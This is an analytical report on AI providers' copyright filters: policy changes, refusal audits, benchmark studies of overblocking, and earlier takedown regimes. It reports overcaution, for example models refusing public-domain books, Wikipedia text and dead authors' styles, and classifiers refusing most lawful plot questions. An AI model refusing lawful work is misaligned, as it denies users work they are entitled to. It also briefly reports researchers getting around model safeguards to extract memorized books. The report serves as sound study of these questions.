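Providers have changed their rules on characters and visual styles much faster than the law has changed. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 image model declined requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. On March 25, 2025, exactly a year before *Cox*, OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT and relaxed its refusal rules generally. The new generator still refused to imitate the styles of individual living artists but allowed the styles of studios. Within days, users were sharing family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, across social media. OpenAI loosened its rules while facing contributory infringement claims in New York, so the threat of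 secondary liability did not prevent the change.

Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, changed in the opposite direction within days of its release on September 30, 2025. Shortly before the release, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had told studios their characters could appear unless they opted out. Users immediately made videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu. On October 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that rights holders would get "more granular control over generation of characters", in a system closer to opt-in. Many requests for famous characters then failed. The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, publicly demanded action on October 6, too late to have prompted Altman's announcement, although studios may have complained privately before then. No court changed the rules on contributory liability between the release and the announcement.

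On December 11, Disney announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. According to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, Disney planned a three-year license for Sora and ChatGPT to generate certain animated characters, along with costumes, vehicles and settings from its Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars* films. Disney sent Google its cease-and-desist letter in the same week, so it was threatening legal action over Google's pictures of Elsa while preparing to license videos of her to OpenAI. By February 2026, Gemini was refusing many Disney characters.

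A provider that has paid for some characters also has a reason to block the rest, because it will want to show other studios that their characters must be paid for too. But the Disney deal ended in March 2026, in the same week as *Cox*, when OpenAI said that it would close Sora and Disney gave up the planned investment. Sora would have been one of the best services for a before-and-after test.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, responded to complaints in much the same way. After it released its Seedance 2.0 video model in February 2026, a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread widely. Disney and Paramount sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop using their characters, and within days it promised stronger safeguards. It planned to sell the model abroad, so it had commercial as well as legal reasons to calm the studios.

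Midjourney made a different choice under the same American law. According to the Brooklyn Law School article, Warner Bros.' complaint includes pictures of Batman, Bugs Bunny, and Tom and Jerry that Midjourney produced on request. The studio also accuses the company of displaying such pictures on its Explore page, where subscribers see what others have made. It alleges that Midjourney at first stopped subscribers from turning such pictures into videos, then lifted the restriction. If so, Midjourney loosened a copyright filter in 2025 while a studio lawsuit was already pending.

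### One program, two sets of rules

Adobe's Photoshop includes both unfiltered and filtered tools. A user can cut Elsa out of a still from *Frozen*, paste her into a holiday photograph and repaint her gown without Photoshop checking whether the picture is protected. If the same user selects an empty area and types a request into Generative Fill, which Adobe added in 2023, the request goes to Adobe's servers. Adobe can refuse it or discard the result for breaking its guidelines, which forbid infringement and content such as nudity. Users have often complained that Generative Fill rejects innocent edits, especially of photographs that show skin.

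Adobe's general attitude to copyright can't explain the difference, because the customer, the company and sometimes even the picture are the same in both cases. The difference fits the law on direct and vicarious liability, but it also fits a simpler business explanation. When Generative Fill blocks a request, a designer loses one attempt, while a brush that blocked painting could make Photoshop useless for a whole job.

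Adobe also reduces its need for filters. It says it trained its own image model, Firefly, on licensed stock pictures, openly licensed work and material out of copyright, and it offers some business customers an indemnity. A model trained on few pictures of Elsa will draw her badly, whatever the prompt. In 2025, Adobe began letting Photoshop users choose models from Google and other companies for Generative Fill, and its claims about training data do not cover those models. What a user can generate in Photoshop may therefore depend on the model they choose.

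Manual tools generally don't block content, but Photoshop is a well-known exception. Since 2003, it has refused to open detailed scans of many banknotes, using detection software that a group of central banks supplied and Adobe adopted voluntarily. The block also hinders some lawful work. US rules allow one-sided color pictures of banknotes that are much smaller or larger than the originals, but an artist who wants to start from a full-size scan has to use another program.

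A banknote filter is tolerable because there are a limited number of designs, each with features that software can recognize reliably. Few customers have a lawful need for an exact copy, and the central banks provided the detector. A brush tool filter for a cartoon character such as Elsa would have none of these advantages. Photoshop's treatment of money suggests that a company may filter a creative tool even without liability if the filter is inexpensive and seldom annoys anyone.

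### What audits of chatbots have found

Outside audits show large differences between services subject to the same law. In March 2024, Patronus AI, a company that evaluates models, gave four language models 100 prompts asking for text from copyrighted books. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced copyrighted text in response to 44 percent of them, Mistral's Mixtral to 22 percent, Meta's Llama 2 to 10 percent and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to 8 percent. Claude never supplied the opening passage of a book when asked for it.

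These models are long out of date, and 100 prompts is a small sample, but the gap between 44 and 8 percent is too large to be chance. All four companies were subject to the same American rule of contributory liability, though their exposure differed. Music publishers had sued Anthropic five months earlier over recited lyrics, while authors had sued OpenAI and Meta mainly over training. Still, a common legal rule can't by itself explain a fivefold difference in behavior, and the companies' own choices clearly mattered.

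Another audit suggests that many refusals have nothing to do with copyright. The Future of Free Speech, a research organization, reported in February 2024 that six chatbots had refused more than 40 percent of 140 requests to write about controversial but lawful subjects. Many of the requests asked for an argument on one side of a political dispute, which copyright law gives no reason to refuse. A company that turned down so much lawful political writing was probably cautious in general, and that caution may also explain some of its copyright refusals.

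Neither audit measures how often ordinary users meet a copyright refusal. The prompt writers chose difficult prompts, and OpenAI's expert examined real conversations but counted only the copying that got through. The missing figures are the number of real requests that a copyright filter blocked and the share of those that were lawful. Providers have the logs to calculate both but little reason to publish the results.

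### Did providers loosen their filters after Cox?

There is no clear public example of a provider loosening a copyright filter because of *Cox*. The best-documented change since the decision was toward more restriction. In late July 2026, four months after the ruling, reporters noticed that ChatGPT had stopped imitating famous authors. *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026) describes tests by Ars Technica in which ChatGPT declined to write in Stephen King's "exact style" and instead offered an original scene built on "small-town dread".

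Keverenge's article described the rule as covering living authors. Moon's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (2026) and Euronews' *Copyright win* (2026) reported refusals for dead authors too, and Euronews' headline example was Ernest Hemingway. Copyright doesn't protect any author's style, and some of Hemingway's books, including *The Sun Also Rises*, are in the public domain in the United States, so the refusal blocks a good deal of lawful writing.

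Contributory liability is an unlikely reason for the change, since *Cox* had just reduced it. A more likely reason is OpenAI's defense of its training. An author suing OpenAI could use a convincing imitation of a Stephen King novel as evidence of market dilution, the harm that Judge Chhabria described, and refusing to write one makes such evidence harder to produce. Public relations may also have been a reason, because many authors dislike being imitated even when it is legal.

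The dates of the main changes are easier to compare side by side.

| What changed | When | What happened shortly before | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub offers to block matching code | June 2022 | Programmers complained about recited code | The start of paid sales |
| OpenAI filters recited text in ChatGPT | Probably between early 2023 and June 2024 | The Times's letter, and perhaps its lawsuit | Licensing deals with other publishers |
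| ChatGPT allows the styles of studios | March 2025 | OpenAI released a new image model | Competition for users |
| Sora 2 restricts characters | October 2025 | Users made many videos of famous characters | Talks with studios about licenses |
| Gemini refuses many Disney characters | By February 2026 | Disney sent Google a letter | Disney's deal with OpenAI |
| ByteDance promises stronger safeguards | February 2026 | Disney and Paramount sent letters | Plans to sell the model abroad |
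| ChatGPT stops imitating authors | By July 2026 | *Cox* narrowed contributory liability | Pending fair use disputes over training |

Most of the restrictions came after complaints. That supports the view that providers respond to copyright owners, but it doesn't show which threat prompted the restrictions, because a studio's letter raises the risk of a direct claim, a secondary claim, higher damages for willful infringement, bad publicity and a lost license at the same time.

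Timing is more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. The *Cox* decision can't explain anything that happened in 2025, except perhaps through anticipation, since the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case that June and heard arguments in December. A change in liability law also couldn't have caused Sora's reversal within four days. The old rules may still have influenced it, though, because ignoring specific complaints was riskier when Altman made his announcement than it is now.

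The lack of visible loosening is also weak evidence that secondary liability never mattered, because companies don't announce when they shorten a block list. They may be waiting to see whether appeals courts accept the reading of *Cox* in *Grecco v. Twitter*, or whether Congress steps in. Indemnities, court agreements and the defense of training also keep some filters in place regardless of *Cox*.

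A convincing test would send the same requests to the same services before and after March 2026. It would also need a comparison group that *Cox* doesn't affect, such as requests for pictures of real politicians, since copyright isn't the main reason to refuse them. Suppose a service refused 70 percent of requests for protected characters before the ruling and 50 percent afterwards, while its refusal rate for requests for politicians fell from 40 percent to 30. The company would seem to have become 10 points more permissive in general. Only the other 10 points of the drop for protected characters could be an effect of *Cox*, and even those might come from a new license or a better classifier.

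The most revealing service to examine would be a small American website with no model training to defend in court, no foreign users and no promise to indemnify customers. *Cox* removed more of such a site's reasons to filter than of OpenAI's or Google's.

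## How accurately filters separate infringing from lawful output

Providers don't publish how many lawful requests their filters refuse, so outside researchers run controlled tests with requests whose legal status they know. Many of these tests count the copies that get through but not the lawful requests that the model refuses.

### Old poems and new novels

*SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models for the text of 50 copyrighted best sellers, 100 public-domain books, 100 copyrighted song lyrics and 100 public-domain poems. A model that correctly distinguished copyrighted from public-domain text would refuse most requests for the copyrighted books and lyrics and none for the public-domain works. Four of the models differed in how they responded.

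| Model | Copyrighted books refused | Public-domain books refused | Copyrighted lyrics refused | Public-domain poems refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2% | 58.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 3.5% | 48% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% | 2.5% | 14.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused the same share of requests for books whether or not the books were in copyright. In one example, Claude 3 declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, because it was "copyrighted material". Gemini 1.5 Pro refused only the lawful requests for books. GPT-4o distinguished the two groups best of the four models, but it refused only about half of the requests for copyrighted books, and that rate depended heavily on the wording of the request.

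A model that doesn't refuse a request for a novel's text won't necessarily copy it, since it can't recite a novel it never memorized. These models are also long obsolete. Evidence about newer ones is thinner, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT models sometimes cited copyright when they refused to repeat Wikipedia text, which its license lets anyone copy with credit.

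### Filters for copied passages

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024), Wei, Shi and colleagues compared eight ways to stop a model from reciting particular texts. They trained a Llama 2 model further on CNN articles so that it memorized them, then applied each method. They also asked the model factual questions about the articles, because copyright doesn't protect facts.

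No method did well on every measure. Without any defense, the model scored 40.5 out of 100 on the factual questions. Four versions of "unlearning", which retrains a model to forget chosen text, cut that score to between 17 and 28. An exact-match filter cut the score only to 36 but missed near-duplicates of the articles.

A year later, *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from rewording copied text. The filter compares each answer with an index of news articles, and a second model rewrites any long match. Before filtering, about 20 percent of a Llama 3.1 model's answers contained a copied passage of more than 100 characters. Afterwards almost none did, and the model answered factual questions about as well as before.

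With a stricter limit of 50 characters, up to 11 percent of answers still contained a match after rewriting. Some matches were names that nobody can reword, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" (62 characters). Refusing every answer that still had a match removed them all but slightly reduced quality. The method doesn't address paraphrase.

In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest recent measurement of both errors in text. They trained two small open-weight models to memorize five public-domain novels, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, and treated the novels as copyrighted. They tested three defenses with 200 prompts of each of three kinds. Each defense was supposed to stop the model from continuing a passage word for word or closely retelling the plot, but let it answer short factual questions, such as who Jonathan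 Harker is.

| Defense, on Llama 3.1 8B | Average share of a passage copied | Effect on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 8% of answers were badly repetitive |
| Steering the model away from words that a specialist in the novels would predict | 19–20% | Answers were slightly worse |
| Retraining the model to prefer refusing | 0.2% | 58% of answers were badly repetitive |
| A classifier that can refuse before the model writes anything | 3% | 16% of questions refused |

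The retraining did much less damage to the second model, Mistral 7B, which gave repetitive answers about 10 percent of the time with or without it. But it also left more copying, at 5.5 percent.

The classifier stopped 87 percent of the requests for verbatim text, but it also refused 168 of the 200 plot questions. With no defense, the study's automatic measure flagged only 10 of the model's 200 answers as too close to the book, so at least 158 of the refusals blocked answers that it would not have flagged. Human readers considered 48 percent of a sample of 50 undefended answers a copyright risk, and by their standard roughly 70 of the refusals were unnecessary. The rate of overblocking therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as copying, and neither the software nor the readers applied the legal test.

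### How much of a book a model can reproduce

In those experiments, the researchers planted the text in the model. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues instead tested what commercial models had already memorized, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

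Most attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less, but the best runs on the first Harry Potter novel recovered about 96 percent of it from Claude, 77 percent from Gemini and 70 percent from Grok. The best run on GPT-4.1 recovered 4 percent. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. They extracted none of a control novel published after the models were trained. These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one, and all four models are now old.

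The Claude run cost about $120, many times the price of the paperback, so few readers would get the novel this way. The result matters more as evidence that the model had memorized the book. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B can also reproduce the entire novel.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90 percent of some books after further training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes the figure because it counts matches as short as five words, such as "two cups on the table", an invented example that any fluent writer might produce. Researchers usually require a match of about 37 words. The study also pooled 100 attempts for each excerpt, or about 100 times as much text as the book, and ran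 no control for chance matches. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper wrote the critique because prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the study in court.

A text filter also needs a minimum match length. A five-word minimum would block much ordinary English. A long exact match is much better evidence of copying, but a filter that requires one will miss copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing word for word but an 86 percent chance of reproducing with a few small edits.

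### Characters, celebrities and logos

Tests of image models began with small sets of characters, such as the 50 used in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024). *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas et al., 2026) used 201 characters, celebrities and logos. The researchers work for Sony, whose music business sued Cox. In March 2026, they sent 14 image models 1,809 prompts, some of which named the subject while others only described it.

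The three open-weight models refused no prompts. Among the hosted models, Stability AI's three refused about 1 percent, Google's three refused between 5 and 11 percent, and OpenAI's two refused 11 and 16 percent. Runway's model refused 31 percent, and Amazon's two refused 37 and 50 percent. Most models returned a recognizable protected subject for 30 to 45 percent of the prompts.

The Runway and Amazon models refused about 80 percent of prompts that named a subject, and nearly all when logos are excluded. They refused far fewer prompts that only described a subject. Across all 14 models, 7 to 8 percent of prompts without a name were refused, and 27 to 28 percent produced a recognizable subject.

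Every prompt targeted a protected subject, so the study can't show how often these services refuse lawful requests. It used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to detect protected subjects in images. This detector was right on 68 percent of 14,809 images that people had labeled. Its published scores imply that it found about 86 percent of the images with a protected subject but also flagged nearly half of the others. The second figure may be too high, because the labels recorded whether one particular subject was present, while the detector looked for any protected subject. Even so, the study's estimates of how often models produced protected subjects are probably less certain than they look.

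An earlier test had the same weakness. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) made lawful look-alikes by telling an image generator to leave the character out. According to Hoag and colleagues, detectors generally found more than 80 percent of the infringing pictures, but more than 40 percent of the pictures they flagged were lawful.

### Why the task is hard

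A filter can measure resemblance, but infringement also depends on facts that are not in the output. Some resemblance isn't copying. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compared 2,500 pictures from each of two image models with human paintings, using thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent. Only 7 pictures exceeded a threshold, and each showed a different subject from the painting it matched, sharing only features such as warm colors and painterly texture.

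Filters can also miss infringement when a picture copies only one part of a work. *AMCR* (2025) explains that a similarity score for the whole image can miss a small logo or one iconic element, because the rest of the picture dilutes the match. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) used human judges because automated detectors tend to give false positives and distance measures miss even some obvious infringements.

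Even perfect recognition of protected material would not separate infringing from lawful output. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) points out that labeling material unauthorized does not determine whether it is legal. Matching systems such as YouTube's Content ID are supposed to allow for fair use but often fail to, and they can't detect whether a use is licensed.

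Filters' lack of licensing information is a bigger problem with AI agents, because agents can find and reuse existing pictures without generating anything. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave agents commercial jobs such as designing merchandise and building websites. The agents chose copyrighted works even when public-domain alternatives were available. A filter that checked only a picture's appearance couldn't determine whether the client had bought the rights.

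Prompts reveal even less. A parent who types "Elsa on a bicycle" may want a picture of a daughter called Elsa.

### When most blocks are mistakes

When infringement is rare, most of the outputs a filter blocks can be lawful, even if it classifies almost every output correctly. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 infringes, and a filter blocks 95 percent of infringing outputs and 1 percent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would block 95 of the 100 that infringe and 999 of the 99,900 that are lawful. About 91 percent of the 1,094 blocked outputs would be lawful.

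The result depends mainly on how common infringement is among the outputs.

| Share of outputs that infringe | Correct blocks per 100,000 outputs | Mistaken blocks per 100,000 outputs | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | about 1,000 | 99.9% |

*Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) tested a detector on 251 videos, 139 of which showed copyrighted subjects. The detector flagged 138 of those and cleared all 112 others. Because the test included only 112 lawful videos, the detector's true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.6 percent. At that rate, if 1 video in 1,000 infringed, about 96 percent of the videos it blocked would be lawful.

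A filter with many mistaken blocks may still be worth having if each infringing output does enough harm. In the earlier model of blocking one character, an infringing picture did 50 cents of harm and a lawful one was worth 20 cents to the user. At those values, the 95 correct blocks prevent $47.50 of harm and the 999 mistaken ones cost users about $200. The filter would break even if an infringing output did about $2.10 of harm. That much harm is plausible for a chapter of a new novel but less so for another picture of Elsa.

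If 1 output in 1,000 infringes, a filter must flag fewer than about 1 in 1,000 lawful outputs for at least half of its flags to be correct. Long exact matches can probably meet that standard as evidence of copying, but the results for character detectors don't show that those detectors can.

### Real requests and company thresholds

Laboratory tests can't show which row of that table describes a real service. Researchers choose prompts that are likely to produce protected material, whereas most users make ordinary requests, such as for help with an email or a picture for a birthday card. The real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI's expert examined can't answer the question either, because the company's filter had already screened them.

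The training data that models repeat is often harmless. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found software licenses, standard code, Bible passages and notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers among the longest matches from several open models. A matching filter that ignored copyright status would block many of these. The finding may not apply to commercial chatbots, because at least some of the open models were trained mainly on openly licensed or public-domain text and so had fewer copyrighted novels to repeat.

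The threshold is also hidden. A company can make the same classifier strict or lenient, and a stricter setting catches more copies but causes more mistaken refusals. A published benchmark may use a threshold that no company has chosen. Tests of a live service reflect the company's choices, but they usually combine all its filters into one refusal rate. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the filters separately on harmless requests that sound dangerous. A classifier outside the model blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent. A company could change most of that combined rate by adjusting the classifier, without retraining the model. The test did not involve copyright, but combined refusal rates pose the same difficulty for copyright filters.

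Repeating a test can at least show whether the overall rate has changed. Hoag and colleagues ran their test in March 2026, the month of the *Cox* decision, so it could serve as the baseline for a before-and-after comparison. The celebrities in their test could serve as the comparison group, because copyright doesn't protect a person's likeness.

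## What liability rules did to blocking by earlier internet services

Web hosts, video sites and search engines had to decide what to block long before image generators did, and outsiders could see more of what they removed. Researchers have checked samples of complaints by hand, sent companies false complaints, and compared countries that changed their laws at different times. The evidence has large gaps, but it covers how companies behave when their legal risk changes, which tests of AI services do not yet cover.

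### What section 512 asks of a company

Congress created the American safe harbor for online services in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Its conditions are in *Limitations on liability relating to material online*, section 512 of the U.S. Code's copyright title. The safe harbor covers four activities: carrying traffic, as Cox does; keeping temporary copies of pages so they load faster; storing material for users, as YouTube does; and linking to material elsewhere, as a search engine does. A company that meets the conditions owes no damages for its users' infringement, although a court can still order specific steps, such as closing an account.

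Every company that wants this protection must reasonably apply a policy of terminating repeat infringers, which Cox failed to do. Carriers have few other duties, and Justice Sotomayor warned that the *Cox* decision left them no reason to carry out even this one.

Hosts and search engines must also respond to notices. If a photographer finds her picture on a stranger's web page, she can send the hosting company a notice that identifies the picture and the page and states her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The host must promptly remove the picture and tell the stranger, who can send a counter-notice that gives a name and address and accepts a court's jurisdiction. If the stranger does so, the host must restore the picture after 10 to 14 business days unless the photographer sues. Search engines don't have to offer the counter-notice.

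A host can also lose its protection without receiving a notice if it knows of infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement obvious, and leaves the material up. It can lose protection too if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Read literally, this second rule would cover any host that sells advertising and can delete a file. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that control means something more than the ability to remove material, and that the knowledge required by the first rule must concern specific items.

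Section 512's safe harbor does not depend on monitoring, so a host can choose whether to filter. Human review is riskier. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit held that the blogging service LiveJournal might lose the safe harbor because its moderators had approved posts before they appeared, which could make the posts the company's own.

Hosts face penalties as lopsided as those for a generative provider. A host that ignores a valid notice risks statutory damages, while one that removes lawful material in good faith and follows the counter-notice procedure is not liable to the user. If hosts respond only to these penalties, they will remove nearly everything that copyright owners complain about and won't search for other infringing material.

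### What companies did with takedown notices

The evidence supports part of that prediction. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. Most of the services said they acted conservatively and removed material even when they doubted the claim. Four removed everything they were asked to. One company with a review board for hard cases described each rejection as "betting the company". Another asked senders to withdraw notices that ignored fair use, but removed the material if they refused.

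Several services that depended on a loyal community of users rejected some bad notices, because users might leave if their work was unfairly removed. At one large company, as many as fifteen people might examine a single difficult request.

Urban and colleagues checked the validity of a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from the 108 million that a public archive collected over six months in 2013. Nearly all asked Google to remove links from its web search. Law students compared each request with the work and the page it named. In 4.2 percent of requests, the page plainly didn't contain the work. One request to protect recordings by the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. Altogether, 28.4 percent raised some question about their validity, most often because they did not properly identify the work or the copy. Fair use was a possible issue in 7.3 percent.

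A critique on a University of Akron blog called the study overblown and its data incomplete. Its objection to how people use the 28.4 percent figure is fair, because a questionable request isn't necessarily wrong. Roughly 70 percent of the sampled requests targeted torrent and file-search sites, where much of the material probably does infringe. Google, which receives most of these notices, also helped to fund the research. But the researchers assumed a request was valid if the page had disappeared, which would hide some errors, so the 4.2 percent figure is a reasonable low estimate of outright mistakes.

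Requests to Google's image search were much worse. In a second sample of 1,732, about 70 percent raised serious questions, largely because one person had sent more than half of them. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) reports that Google removed 58.8 percent of the links in this sample. Even if Google granted every sound request, questionable removals made up at least 29 percent of the sample. Google still rejected many requests, so it was not granting them automatically.

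In most of these samples, a researcher had to judge afterwards whether the material was lawful. A 2004 experiment in the Netherlands avoided this problem by using a text that was clearly lawful to post. The researcher, Sjoera Nas, posted an 1871 work by the Dutch author Multatuli with ten internet companies, stating that it was in the public domain, and then complained about it in the name of an invented rights holder. Seven of the companies took it down, though ten is a small sample.

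The largest services now receive too many removal requests to review them carefully. A review by CREATe, a British copyright research center, found that Google received only 734 notices between 2002 and 2005. In 2025, Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests, many for pages it had never indexed, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*.

These studies mostly look for lawful material that companies removed. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) notes that there is little data on the opposite error, leaving infringing material up after a proper notice. Without that data, nobody can tell whether hosts are too cautious overall or just careless, making both kinds of error.

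### Content ID and the claims nobody disputes

Section 512 doesn't require a host to filter, but YouTube introduced the filtering system now called Content ID in 2007, after Viacom sued it for $1 billion that March. The lawsuit was probably one reason. YouTube also needed licenses from studios and record companies, and the system let it share advertising revenue with them.

When Content ID matches an upload to a recording that an approved owner supplied, the owner can block the video, track it or take its advertising income. According to YouTube's latest figures, summarized in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, the 4,454 owners who used the system in 2025 accounted for more than 99 percent of all copyright actions on the site. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51 percent of the total, and won 67 percent of those disputes.

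A low dispute rate may mean that nearly all the claims are right, or that people with good cases don't bother or don't dare to complain. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, so if every undisputed claim was right, only about 0.35 percent of all claims were wrong. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones, the error rate would be 67 percent, which is surely far too high because people mostly dispute claims they think are mistaken. But the 0.35 percent figure is correct only if everyone with a good case complained.

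Even the disputes that uploaders won are hard to interpret. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, a claim expires if the owner doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days. YouTube counts that as a win for the uploader, although the owner may have decided that the video earned too little advertising revenue to justify a response.

Uploaders also have much less reason to complain when an owner collects advertising income from their video than when the owner has it removed. In 2025, owners chose to collect advertising income on more than 90 percent of Content ID claims, so most of the videos stayed up. Uploaders contested 9.9 percent of the removals that owners requested through YouTube's web form, about 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. Some of the difference comes from the quality of the requests, since YouTube considered more than 6 percent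 of those on the web form to be likely false claims of ownership.

A direct test suggests that many errors go undisputed. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, uploaded several thousand private videos to YouTube with music whose copyright status they knew. Content ID flagged about 45 percent of the videos it should have left alone and missed about 45 percent of those it should have flagged. These rates apply only to the music they chose, so they don't mean that 45 percent of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are wrong.

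Bechtold and colleagues found that the matching technology was advanced and attributed the problems to the rules around it. Dishonest claimants caused the false flags, and major record labels got better protection than independent ones because of how YouTube grants access to the system. An AI provider that builds a list of protected characters from studios' letters could easily repeat both problems, even with an excellent classifier.

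### Europe makes platforms responsible for uploads

The European Union moved much closer to requiring filters. Brieske and Peukert explain in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* that platforms there had generally not been directly liable for users' infringing uploads unless they actively contributed to the infringement. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive made large sharing platforms liable for unlicensed uploads unless they make best efforts to get a license and to keep out works that owners have identified to them, act quickly on notices, and try to prevent the same work from being uploaded again.

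The second condition is very hard for a large platform to meet without automated filters. Article 17 also prohibits platforms from blocking lawful uploads, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the article in April 2022 on the understanding that a filter must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful material. National laws mostly repeat the prohibition without specifying how to comply. *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2024), by COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for the public domain, lists only five countries with specific safeguards that apply before a platform blocks anything: Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Germany and Sweden.

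Germany's safeguard, for example, presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of a work, combines it with other material, and takes no more than 15 seconds of film or sound or 160 characters of text. The platform has to leave the upload up while the owner's complaint is pending. Engineers can program a rule like this, but it protects a 14-second clip of little merit and not an excellent one-minute parody.

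Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *Mandate to overblock?*, compared Germany, whose law took effect on August 1, 2021, with France, whose law took effect nearly four months later, though they describe the gap as five months. They checked which of 83,676 videos from German and French channels in an older sample had disappeared between 2019 and 2022. In categories prone to copyright claims, removals differed significantly between the two countries. The variety of genres available fell in both countries, and fell more in Germany.

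This result is suggestive but weak evidence. The two countries had different rules for only a few months of a three-year period, and some uploaders may have deleted their own videos. Germany also had stronger protection for users than France, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an earlier start from the effect of a different law. YouTube had also been running Content ID in both countries for over a decade.

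The same reform also expanded what users may do. Before the directive, only 9 member states had fully adopted the EU's copyright exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. By 2024, 23 of the 26 that had implemented the directive had fully adopted it, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Article 17*. Broader user rights may not change what platforms remove, however. Fiala and Husovec cite a study of music parodies on YouTube by Kristofer Erickson and Martin Kretschmer, which found that copyright owners' preferences affected takedown rates but changes in the legality of parody did not. Of the legal changes described here, the change in parody law is the closest to what happened after *Cox*, and platforms don't seem to have removed less in response.

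### Mazes in a laboratory

Fiala and Husovec recreated the incentives of notice and takedown in a game played by 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. They used a game because many things change at once on a real platform, while in a game they could change one rule and keep the rest the same.

One player acted as the platform and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a path through it. A maze with a path counted as unlawful content, which the platform was supposed to remove. A second player acted as the creator and had 30 seconds to study the same maze. A removal cost the creator 4 of the 10 tokens each player received per round. Every unlawful item the platform kept added 10 percentage points to its risk of losing all its earnings from a set of five rounds. It faced no penalty for removing lawful items.

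The creator could spend 2 tokens on a counter-notice, which cost the platform 1 token and had a 25 percent chance of succeeding. In half of the experiment, a creator whose counter-notice failed could also pay 5 tokens to take the case to an outside dispute body that always ruled correctly. If the creator won, the platform had to reverse its decision and pay 8 tokens in compensation.

| In the last 15 rounds | Counter-notice only | With the outside body |
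|---|---|---|
| Lawful items the platform first removed | about 57% | about 37% |
| Unlawful items the platform first kept | about 26% | about 38% |
| Removals the creator contested | 12% | 44% |
| Cases decided correctly in the end | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Without the outside body, the players learned to remove too much. Mistakes rose from 28 percent of decisions in the first half of the session to 42 percent in the second, and wrongful removals rose from 59 to 72 percent of mistakes. Creators learned to stop complaining. This matters for the Content ID figures because a low complaint rate in the laboratory accompanied a very high error rate.

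The outside body helped mainly by correcting platforms' mistakes afterward. It made their first decisions more accurate only for easy mazes. For difficult ones, platforms were right 55 percent of the time, about the same as without the body, because a stronger incentive can't help someone who can't tell the right answer. A classifier asked to recognize satire probably has the same limitation.

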